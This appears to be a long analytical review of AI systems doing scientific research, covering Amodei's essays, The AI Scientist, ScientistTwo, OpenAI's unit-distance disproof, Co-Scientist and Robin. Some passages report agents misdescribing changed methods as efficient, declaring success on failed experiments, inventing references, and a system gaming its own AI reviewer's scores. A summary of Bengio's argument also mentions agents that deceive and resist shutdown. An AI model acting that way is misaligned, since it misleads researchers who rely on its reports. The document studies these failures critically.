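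Amodei gives several reasons for thinking that a shortage of talent holds biology back. A tiny number of researchers make the major discoveries in biology, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of these discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists first came across CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Successful projects often began as cheap side projects. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many geniuses could work on them at the same time.

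As with the citation data on scientists' careers, repeated success could come from a good laboratory as well as from talent. CRISPR is better evidence, because someone might have seen its use sooner by thinking harder about published results. However, biologists did not confirm what it does in bacteria until 2007, so experiments account for part of the 25-year delay. Amodei also says that a lack of support from other scientists delayed some discoveries, including mRNA vaccines. More clever researchers would not solve that unless funders listened to them. Cheap side projects are also not typical of all science, since some work, such as detecting gravitational waves, is expensive.

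Amodei accepts that intelligence is not enough and lists five things that would hold his geniuses back:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead |
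| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits |
| Physical laws | Nothing can travel faster than light |

He thinks the geniuses would gradually find ways round some of these limits, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with tests on cells. But he still predicts a tenfold increase rather than a hundredfold one because of the limits. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments have to happen in sequence and some will fail the first time. He describes all these figures as guesses.

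Amodei kept the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he imagined a country of 50 million geniuses and wrote that such AI might be only one or two years away. He noted that models had begun to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems and were writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on their successors. He runs a company that sells such models, so he has an interest in people believing these claims, although most of the 2026 essay is about the dangers.

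The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano had already proposed a similar goal, the Nobel Turing Challenge, which is to build a highly autonomous AI system that does research as well as the best human scientists and makes some discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Amodei's geniuses would do what biologists already do, only faster and better. Kitano (2021) suggests in *Nobel Turing Challenge* that AI might instead practise "an alternative form of science", free of the limits of human thinking. If so, the most productive system might not resemble any human scientist, and looking for an artificial Einstein could be a mistake.

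### The AI Scientist

Most systems that attempt whole research projects work on machine learning, where the experiments take place entirely on computers. The best known is Sakana AI's The AI Scientist. The first version, released in 2024, needed people to supply working code for each topic. *The AI Scientist-v2*, from 2025, removed this requirement. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe both versions in the journal *Nature*. The newer one works as follows:

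1. **Ideas.** People give the system a broad topic. A language model writes short proposals, each with a problem, a method and an expected result. It also searches databases of published papers, to avoid repeating existing work.
2. **Experiments.** Another model writes code for an experiment and runs it. If the code crashes or the graphs are unclear, the system marks the attempt as faulty. It then repairs some faulty attempts and builds on the most promising of the others, so the attempts branch like a tree. It first gets a basic version working, then adjusts the settings, runs the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method to see which ones matter.
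3. **Write-up.** The system fills in a conference template section by section from its notes and graphs, and searches for papers to cite.
4. **Review.** A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject it.

Lu and colleagues tested the Automated Reviewer on papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had already judged. They averaged its success rates on accepted and rejected papers. For papers from 2025, which could not have been in its training data, the average was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference. But the program accepted 52% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers, who turned down many more good papers. A reviewer this lenient would do a poor job of screening papers from a system that can produce them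 in bulk.

The team also submitted three AI-written papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept". This was above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as it had planned to do with any paper that succeeded. The other two papers did not reach the required standard.

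Sakana AI describes this as passing "a rigorous human peer-review process", which is generous. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, and Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The workshop also specialised in negative results. The accepted paper reported what an editorial in The Point called an "unusually underwhelming" finding, that a particular technique had failed to improve how neural networks learn.

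People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, although they did not change the ideas, the code or the text. Lu and colleagues reply that the system would have produced the same three papers without this help, along with others, at a greater total cost. That is true, but someone would then have had to find the three good papers among the rest. Choosing what to pursue is a large part of research, so this project was not quite autonomous.

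### Four attempts and three failures

Other researchers got worse results when they tried something similar. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, linked six AI agents together, each responsible for a stage of research, and gave them only basic tools. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code and the paper. Four ideas got as far as experiments:

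| Idea | How the attempt ended |
|---|---|
| Have AI agents coordinate with one another without practice | Failed during the experiments, after two runs |
| Plan ahead using a learned model of an unpredictable environment | Failed when the results were evaluated |
| Train such a model to match how images look instead of reproducing them exactly | Failed when the results were evaluated |
| Detect attempts to get round a chatbot's safety rules by measuring how much its answers vary in meaning | Led to a published paper, after two runs |

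In the second attempt, the coding agent ran into time limits after finishing only 1% of the training. It then replaced the planned method with a simpler, more familiar one, and described the change as more efficient and in line with the latest research. The experiment no longer tested the original idea. Trehan and Chopra call this "implementation drift", and it affected all three failed attempts. The agents also used outdated software despite instructions not to, forgot earlier decisions, declared success when an experiment had plainly failed, and judged poorly which experiments were worth doing.

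The fourth attempt produced another negative result, which was that the proposed method for detecting such attacks is unreliable. The paper appeared at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI system as first author and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. Three AI reviewers and one human reviewer evaluated the paper. People again took part in the research. They asked researchers who had written earlier papers which ideas looked promising, stopped most of the failing experiments themselves, and edited the final text, partly to tone down its claims.

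These failures are good evidence about mid-2025 models in a deliberately simple set-up, but weaker evidence about autonomous research in general, because the models and the systems built around them have improved a great deal since.

### ScientistTwo

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, built mainly at Google and using Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. ScientistTwo starts from a machine-learning paper accepted at a leading conference, together with its code, and tries to find a better method. It lists the existing method's weaknesses, proposes fixes and ranks these by novelty. It then tests the most novel ones on a small part of the data, drops those that do badly and runs the others in full. It uses both successes and failures to develop the next round of ideas.

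Once ScientistTwo has a winning method, it removes parts of the method to see which ones matter, then writes a paper. An AI reviewer criticises the draft, and the system runs further experiments to answer the criticisms. On average, a project takes two and a half days and costs $3,765.

ScientistTwo beat the published method in 86 of 107 cases. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains pulled up the average.

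Three sets of judges evaluated the papers. ScholarPeer, an AI reviewer, gave them an average of 7.5 out of 10, but the system had used ScholarPeer's criticisms to revise its drafts. A second AI reviewer, from Stanford, had played no part in the revisions. It gave the papers 5.7 on average and would have accepted 72% of them. It gave 5.5 to the human papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference and 6.1 to a group of papers that the ICML 2026 conference had singled out as especially good.

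One test suggests that the system learned to raise its own reviewer's scores. On 49 of the papers, a second round of revision raised the average ScholarPeer score from 6.9 to 7.6, while the Stanford score fell from 5.8 to 5.7. The second round probably did little to improve the research.

Nine experienced human reviewers, the third set of judges, compared 33 of the papers with accepted human ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means equally good, the average overall score was 3.0. The reviewers preferred ScientistTwo's choice of comparisons and test data (3.5) and very slightly preferred the humans' methods (2.9). These ratings are better evidence than the AI scores, but they cover only projects in which the system had succeeded, and Nam and colleagues ran the evaluation themselves.

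*Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests AI agents on open research problems, gives a reason to trust human judges more than automated grading. Its automated grading agreed with experts in all 41 cases on whether a paper had done what was asked. For the major weaknesses that experts pointed out and the grading covered, the two agreed about 80% of the time. The paper concludes that automated grading can check necessary conditions but that experts still have to judge scientific merit.

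ScientistTwo has overcome some of the failures that Trehan and Chopra found. It regularly finishes long projects, and it compares its results with a published standard, which makes it harder to declare success too early. Other problems remained until Nam and colleagues added agents to correct them. An audit of 50 papers produced without these agents found that the system had invented 19 of 1,840 references, broken the rules of the task once, and described its method inaccurately in 11 papers. With the agents, the audit found none of these faults in the 49 remaining papers.

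That last correction changed the description to match the code. This makes the description accurate, but it does not ensure that the code tested the idea the system had set out to test, which was the problem with implementation drift. ScientistTwo also had an easier task because it began with working code and a clear measure of success, while Trehan and Chopra's agents had to set up their experiments themselves.

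The clearest remaining weakness is in judging what is worth doing. People had already chosen all 107 problems and shown that progress on them was possible. Nam and colleagues say that the system does not yet consistently match the best conference papers, which introduce new concepts. They want future versions to go beyond "local algorithmic refinements". Improving a known method by a few per cent is useful, but it is not a breakthrough.

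### The unit distance problem

A single AI model working on one problem in pure mathematics has come much closer to what Amodei describes. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair contains two points.

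Erdős found that shrinking the grid gives more. In a grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edges has 12 others exactly 5 units away. Four lie straight along the rows and columns, and the other eight are 3 steps in one direction and 4 in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². If the whole grid shrinks to a fifth of its size, those distances become 1, and there are about 6n pairs. Other distances work even better in very large grids, and the number of pairs reaches

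n<sup>1 + C/log log n</sup>

where C is a constant. As n grows, C/log log n falls towards zero, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most mathematicians believed him. The best upper limit that anyone had proved, from 1984, was roughly n<sup>4/3</sup>.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The model was built for general reasoning, not specifically for mathematics.

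The proof starts from Erdős's grid. Its points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes can be factored in this system, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Multiplying these factors in pairs, with repeats allowed, gives 3 + 4i, 3 − 4i and 5, which all lie 5 units from zero. Rotating these three by quarter turns gives the 12 neighbours in the shrunken grid. Using more primes gives more neighbours but requires larger numbers and so a larger grid, which cancels most of the gain.

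The model instead kept the primes fixed and made the number system bigger. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version that needs only one prime, such as 101. Each number in its systems has f coordinates, each a point in a plane, and 101 breaks into f pairs of factors. If there are k + 1 ways to use each pair, there are (k + 1)<sup>f</sup> combinations.

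Factorisation is less tidy in these systems than among ordinary numbers, so not every combination corresponds to an actual number. However, the combinations fall into at most r<sup>2f</sup> classes, where r is a number that does not depend on f. At least one class must therefore contain

(k + 1)<sup>f</sup> / r<sup>2f</sup> = ((k + 1)/r²)<sup>f</sup>

combinations, and the members of one class can be turned into that many different numbers of size exactly 1. A large enough k makes this as plentiful as the proof requires.

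The next step is to take all the numbers in the system that lie within certain bounds and keep only one coordinate of each, which gives a set of points in an ordinary plane. Two points are one unit apart whenever their difference is one of the numbers of size 1. For some fixed A and a larger fixed B, there are at most A<sup>f</sup> points, and twice the number of pairs is at least B<sup>f</sup>. It follows that

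number of pairs ≥ ½ × n<sup>log B / log A</sup>

If A were 10 and B were 11, the exponent would stay at about 1.04 however large f became, whereas in Erdős's grid it falls back towards 1.

The argument requires number systems with larger and larger f and the same r. Number theorists already knew how to build them using structures called infinite class field towers, but hardly anyone had expected these structures to matter for points on a flat surface.

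### What people contributed

Before the model started, mathematicians had supplied the problem, Erdős's grid, and the theory of class field towers. The literature also contained a step much like the step with the classes. OpenAI's staff chose a collection of Erdős's problems to test the model on. According to *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the result. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the presentation with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

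Nine mathematicians checked the proof and reported in the *Remarks* that it was valid. One of them, Will Sawin, noticed that a single prime was enough, where the model had used many. The *Remarks* also names related work that the model's paper should have cited. Its simplified proof gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, but Sawin later raised the exponent to 1.014. This work made the result clearer and stronger, but the decisive idea was in the model's original proof.

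Alon and colleagues also discuss why nobody had found the counterexample before. Thomas Bloom points out that a mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to prove Erdős wrong, believe that other number systems might help, and know the right part of number theory. Sawin shows that replacing the Gaussian integers with any other single system of a suitable kind gives the same result as Erdős's, which misleadingly suggests that there is no reason to try a sequence of larger ones. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of using systems of growing size, but such constructions are hard to think through and often fail.

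The model's written reasoning shows that it spent most of its effort trying to disprove the conjecture. It went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the right one. This is something like what Poincaré described, making many combinations and choosing well among them, and Arul Shankar concludes that such models can have "original ingenious ideas". The reasoning also suggests that one of the failings Trehan and Chopra list has become less severe. They quote Sawhney and Sellke, who observed in earlier work on Erdős's problems with GPT-5 Pro that models were too confident in existing methods, and who were checking this proof a few months later.

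Timothy Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it. He thinks a proof would have needed a major new idea, whereas an expert might have found the counterexample after a few short hints. He still would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. He also expected AI to soon produce more solutions that would be harder to dismiss, and AI systems have since settled other famous problems.

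Melanie Matchett Wood gives two reasons for caution. The announcement does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She also believes that the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof. If she is right, the model succeeded by combining knowledge that usually belongs to several specialists and pursuing at length an approach that most of them would have dismissed, rather than by having an insight beyond human reach.

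That may be enough for a great many discoveries. Wood says that without the model's proof, those experts had no particular reason to come together. Daniel Litt notes that human mathematicians choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous results so far have come from running AI on whole lists of problems, some of which it solves. A company can give a model every problem on such a list, including those that nobody would ever have assembled a team to solve.

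## AI as a collaborator directed by scientists

Unsolved problems in mathematics suit an AI working alone because mathematicians have stated them exactly and experts can check a proof without running experiments. Few questions in biology or chemistry can be stated and checked this way. A biologist looking for a treatment may have hundreds of plausible ideas and enough money to test five, so somebody has to judge which ones to try. Somebody also has to judge how far to trust the results, because each test shows only what a drug did to some cells in a dish.

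People who want AI to be a collaborator think scientists should make these judgements because they have knowledge the AI lacks, such as what their laboratory can do, which published results their colleagues privately distrust and what a patient could tolerate. The AI can search far more papers than anyone could read, including papers from fields that rarely cite each other, and can rewrite an idea hundreds of times. Because their strengths differ, the two together should do better than either alone.

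On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two such systems, Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. Both teams say a scientist would always be involved, according to Nature Asia.

### How Co-Scientist works

Google DeepMind (2026) calls Co-Scientist a "collaborative AI partner". It is a team of agents that all run on one language model, which was Gemini 2.0 in the published tests. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) explain that a scientist starts the work by writing a research goal in ordinary language. The goal can be a single sentence or come with hundreds of papers, and it can include limits, such as which experiments the laboratory can run. Co-Scientist turns the goal into criteria for judging hypotheses, and a supervising agent divides the work among the others.

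A generating agent searches the web for research and writes a first set of hypotheses. Sometimes it simulates a debate between experts, or works out what would have to be true for a discovery to be possible. A reviewing agent throws out ideas that are obviously wrong or not new and checks the rest against the literature. It also splits each hypothesis into its assumptions and examines them separately, since a false assumption may ruin the idea or be easy to replace.

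The hypotheses then enter a tournament. A ranking agent compares them in pairs and picks the winners, after a simulated debate if both are near the top. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, like a chess player's, which starts at 1,200 and rises when it wins. In the standard Elo system, the chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B depends on the gap between their ratings, R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub>:

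chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should therefore beat a newcomer about 76% of the time.

Another agent tries to improve the leading hypotheses by filling gaps, simplifying them or combining the best parts of several. The originals stay in the tournament and each new version has to compete, so a bad revision does little harm. A separate agent looks for recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions. If agents point out in some reviews that a proposed drug cannot get into the brain, for example, they will check for this in all later reviews.

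During the run, the scientist can change the goal, criticise a hypothesis or add their own. At the end, the scientist reads the top-ranked hypotheses and chooses which to test in the laboratory.

As Co-Scientist worked on 203 research goals, the ratings of its best hypotheses rose. But Co-Scientist assigns these ratings itself, so the rise shows only that later hypotheses win more of its debates. On 11 problems, human experts ranked its answers against those of three ordinary language models, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but its lead was small, since the average across all four systems must be 2.5.

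### Drugs for leukaemia and liver disease

Gottweis and colleagues used the AI system Co-Scientist to look for new uses for 2,300 approved drugs, then concentrated on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists read 30 of its top suggestions and picked five drugs to test on leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Three of the five worked, and the most potent, the melanoma drug binimetinib, took effect at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar.

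Some evidence already supported these drugs. Binimetinib had done little for patients in an earlier trial, but their leukaemia had resisted other treatment, and Co-Scientist suggested giving the drug to newly diagnosed patients instead. Three out of five is hard to judge without knowing how many drugs the oncologists would have got right by themselves. The oncologists also deserve some of the credit because they rejected most of the 30 suggestions.

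In a harder test, Co-Scientist had to propose drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia, even in the laboratory. Experts chose three from its list, and one, KIRA6, worked. The table gives the concentration needed for half the maximum effect, so lower numbers mean more sensitive cells.

| Type of cell | KIRA6 needed (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
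| TK6 (not leukaemia, for comparison) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference in sensitivity to KIRA6 between KG-1a and the comparison cells, which could allow a dose that kills the cancer and spares healthy tissue. But NOMO-1 and the comparison cells respond to the drug at nearly the same dose, and the other two kinds of leukaemia need a higher dose than the one that harms the comparison cells. KIRA6 therefore looks promising for one subtype at best.

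Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In MOLM-13 cells, the drugs mostly strengthened each other's effects, while in KG-1a cells some interfered with each other.

The third project concerned liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Experts selected three of Co-Scientist's hypotheses about the chemical switches that control genes, and tested drugs that act on those switches in tiny samples of lab-grown liver tissue. Drugs based on two of the three hypotheses reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer. A blog post, ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), repeats a critic's objection that people had already studied these drugs for liver fibrosis, which would mean that Co-Scientist made good suggestions but not new ones.

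The experts spent little time on this work. For the leukaemia combinations, a clinician wrote the goal in less than an hour, and the final selection took about three hours.

### The Imperial College test

Co-Scientist's best-known result came from a question whose answer the scientists already knew. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that are found in bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. cf-PICIs spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that injects the DNA into a bacterium. Each kind of tail works only on certain bacteria, yet cf-PICIs are found in many species.

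After years of experiments, the team worked out how cf-PICIs get into new species of bacteria. A cf-PICI builds its own head but has no tail, so it takes one from a phage. Imperial College London's *'Microbial piracy' uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* explains that some cf-PICIs can use tails from different species of phage, which lets them enter bacteria of new species.

The team had not yet published this when Google asked them to try Co-Scientist. Penadés says in Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that they realised they had to ask it a question they had already explored. They gave the system brief background and asked how cf-PICIs could exist in so many species. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages. Penadés needed an hour alone to digest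 the news, according to Newser's *In 48 Hours, AI Tool Matches Decade of Superbug Research* (2025). Penadés and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that some of the system's other suggestions led to new research in their laboratories.

In 2023, the team published a paper on how these pieces of DNA take tails from phages, and Co-Scientist had received that paper. ArnoldIT, citing New Scientist, says that the paper contained a version of the hypothesis and complains that the BBC did not mention it. The BBC's story, which Slashdot's *AI Cracks Superbug Problem In Two Days That Took Scientists Years* (2025) reproduces in part, said that the hypothesis "had not been published anywhere else".

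The 2023 paper contained only part of the answer. At the time, the researchers thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but they later discovered that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist therefore had to go beyond the paper, and it may have done so partly by overlooking the same-cell restriction that the scientists believed in. Penadés has said that all the pieces had already been published separately and that the system put them together.

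That is probably the fairest description, and the ability is still useful. Penadés's team said that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved them years. However, headlines such as Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* compare two different tasks. The scientists had to show by experiment that their explanation was true, while Co-Scientist only had to suggest it. Without those experiments, nobody would have known that its first hypothesis was better than its second.

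### Robin and macular degeneration

Robin does more of the research cycle than Co-Scientist because it also analyses experimental results and uses them to choose what to try next. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe using the system to look for a drug for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness.

Robin started with only the name of the disease. It reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten processes that might cause the disease, and ranked them along with ways of testing drugs against each. Its first choice was to help a layer of cells behind the retina swallow more of the debris from the light-sensing cells. It then reviewed about 400 papers and ranked 30 existing drugs that might do this.

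The researchers tested the top five. One of them, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, made the cells swallow more. Robin suggested measuring gene activity in the treated cells, and the measurements showed a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene that helps cells get rid of fats. Robin then proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

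FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), describes the intellectual framework as "entirely AI-driven". The division of labour was less simple than that:

| Stage | What Robin did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Chose which disease process to target | Chose the disease |
| Drugs | Proposed and ranked them | Compared pairs of proposals, to show the ranking model what experts prefer |
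| Experiment | Outlined the test | Worked out the details and doses, and did the laboratory work |
| Analysis | Wrote and ran the code, and interpreted the results | Wrote the instructions for each analysis and prepared the genetic data |
| Next round | Proposed the gene experiment and more drugs | Carried out the tests and decided when to stop |

People also changed the experiment. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because these were available. The test therefore measured how well the cells swallow a substitute for the debris in a real eye.

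The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain too. Robin's analysis found that the drug increased swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues say that the two methods differed mainly in a correction for background signal, which was minimal, so the gap is hard to explain. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts confirmed Robin's conclusions, but they agreed with Robin only that the drug works, not on the size of its effect.

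Much of the idea had again already been published. Robin's search had found one paper in which Y-27632 helped sluggish retinal cells from human donors, and *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells* describes an earlier test of ripasudil on the same type of cell for a different purpose. Ghareeb and colleagues say that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. The *Nature* version, *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026), adds a second candidate, KL001. It also calls Robin's approach "semi-autonomous", which is more accurate than the announcement. Both drugs need further preclinical tests and clinical trials.

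### What published papers leave out

Co-Scientist and Robin did well at connecting findings from different papers. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of what scientists know never gets into papers, so models cannot learn it by reading.

Scientists rely partly on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that they seldom write down. Bisht and colleagues give the example of solid materials that could replace the liquid in batteries. Experienced chemists know which published recipes tend to produce impurities, and which impressive measurements come from the shape of the sample rather than the material. They may recognise that a curve looks wrong without being able to say why.

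The other part is knowledge of failures. Journals prefer positive results, so several laboratories may try a material and give up on it without publishing, and a model will keep recommending it. Even successful papers usually leave out the failed attempts. In a 2016 experiment by Raccuglia and colleagues, which Bisht and colleagues cite, a program trained on unpublished failed attempts to make certain crystals predicted the right conditions for new ones better than experienced chemists did. Gottweis and colleagues also list the lack of negative results among Co-Scientist's limitations.

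Bisht and colleagues add that a model trained on the literature will tend to share the consensus found there. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a crystal that accepted theory ruled out, and they think a model would probably have dismissed it. Many human scientists dismissed it too, so this example does not show that people are better judges. Bisht and colleagues answer that science has ways of correcting individuals, such as replication and criticism, and that asking a second AI is a poor substitute because different models tend to suggest similar hypotheses.

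The most worrying evidence Bisht and colleagues report comes from a study by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised their beliefs in response to contrary evidence in only 26%. The biologists Kevin Dunbar recorded did better on a looser measure, since 12 of the 18 surprises at their meetings led to new hypotheses. If an agent ignores surprising results, a scientist has to notice them.

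### Will better models close the gap?

These may be faults of particular models that better models and training will remove. Co-Scientist's published tests used Gemini 2.0, and Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three are now well behind the best models. Gottweis and colleagues expect newer models to improve Co-Scientist's hypotheses without any change to its design.

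Bisht and colleagues answer that a larger model trained on the same successes still won't learn from failures that nobody published. They also doubt that adding more tools and critics around a model will help much. In the test by Ríos-García and colleagues, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the software around it for only 1.5%.

These figures are a good argument against relying on elaborate teams of agents, but they also partly support the people Bisht and colleagues argue against. If success depends so much on the model, a better model should help a lot, at least with mistakes in reasoning such as ignoring evidence.

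Missing knowledge is a different problem, because a model can't reliably work out a discarded experimental result by reasoning. Bisht and colleagues themselves recommend training models on more than papers, including scientific simulations, records of failed experiments and annotated videos of laboratory work. They also want AI systems to register every hypothesis publicly before testing it, which would preserve a record of the failures. Co-Scientist can already search a laboratory's private data if the scientists provide it. Records of failed experiments are probably easier to supply than tacit knowledge, which scientists often can't put into words.

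This is an argument for keeping scientists involved now, and it gets weaker as the training data improve. Bisht and colleagues accept that autonomous AI scientists are possible and don't dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, where a program can check a proof in seconds.

### An AI that explains but does not act

Another argument for limiting autonomy is safety, and it would apply even if an AI could do all the research well. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues worry that a very capable agent might pursue goals that nobody gave it, deceive people and resist attempts to stop it. They propose instead building a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world but have no goals of its own in it.

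It would have two parts. One would produce theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, taking account of how uncertain they are. Suppose that three theories of a disease have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that they give a new drug a 90%, 40% and 10% chance of working. The answer should combine all three:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.59

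A system that relied only on the leading theory would estimate 90%, which is much too confident. Given an estimate of 59%, a scientist might run another experiment before giving the drug to anyone. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI to check other AI systems by estimating the chance that their proposed actions would cause harm.

Co-Scientist doesn't meet this description, even though people direct it, because its agents plan and act towards a goal. The main weakness of Bengio's proposal is that somebody could connect a Scientist AI to a robotic laboratory and have a simple program run whichever experiment the AI rated most informative. The combined system would act much like an agent. The proposal therefore depends on people continuing to make the decisions, even when automating them would be faster.

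### Supervision in name only

People may stop making those decisions without anyone planning it. If an AI's suggestions are nearly always good, checking them will start to seem like a waste of time, and scientists may approve them with little review. The research would then be autonomous in practice, even if the AI's developers called it a collaborator.

In *Position*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) reviewed the design of AI scientists and found that most of them limit people to setting goals, checking work and approving it. They also gave an agent running on GPT-5-mini ten research tasks and a way to ask its user for help. The agent asked only one question across the ten tasks, and tended to make assumptions when something it needed was missing. When instructed to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and its average score fell from 0.36 to 0.24. The only reply it ever got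 was an automatic message telling it to carry on, so the experiment can't show whether a scientist's answers would have helped.

Bisht and colleagues reply that people will withdraw only from the parts of research where AI has overcome its present weaknesses. This seems too optimistic, because busy scientists may stop using their own judgement while it is still useful, particularly if their rivals already have.

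One sign of whether supervision is real is how often people overrule the AI. The oncologists working with Co-Scientist used their own criteria to choose five drugs from its 30 suggestions. In Robin's first round, the researchers tested the top five drugs on its list. They had some reason to trust the list, because Robin's ranking model had instructions based on experts' preferences. On average, about seven of the model's top ten proposals were also in the experts' top ten. The model was also more consistent, making the same choice 88% of the time when it was shown the same pair again, compared with 61% for the experts. The scientists' judgement still shaped the result, but they had supplied much of it in advance.

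## AI as a research community of many agents

Co-Scientist's agents criticise one another's ideas, but they work for one scientist on one question, and the work ends when the scientist has a list of hypotheses. A scientific community is larger and lasts longer. Its members choose different problems, publish what they find and build on the results of people they have never met. If breakthroughs come from such communities, developers might get more breakthroughs by organising many agents than by improving one.

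### Intelligence as a social product

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make a bold case for this view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. In their account, every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of connecting minds, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language let each generation start from what earlier ones had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let organisations do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy. The authors reject the common picture of future AI as one enormous mind that keeps improving itself.

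Evans and colleagues think language models continue this sequence, because the models learn from the written record of human social life. An agent can also make copies of itself, give each copy part of a problem and combine the results. The researchers therefore want developers to put as much effort into building institutions for agents as into building the agents. A court works because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them, and the researchers think agents need similar roles and rules. People would fill some of these roles, and humans and AI systems would check each other's power.

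This history is a good reason to think that organisation matters, but human societies had few alternatives. They could not enlarge the scribe's brain or let him study for a thousand years, so they increased their knowledge mainly by connecting people. Developers, however, can make a single model larger, run it for longer and train it on the literature of every field. Evans and colleagues cite what happens inside individual models as evidence that organisation helps machines too.

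### Debate inside a single model

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models on 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects. Another AI model read the working and counted four habits of conversation: asking and answering questions, shifting to another viewpoint, setting viewpoints against each other, and reconciling them.

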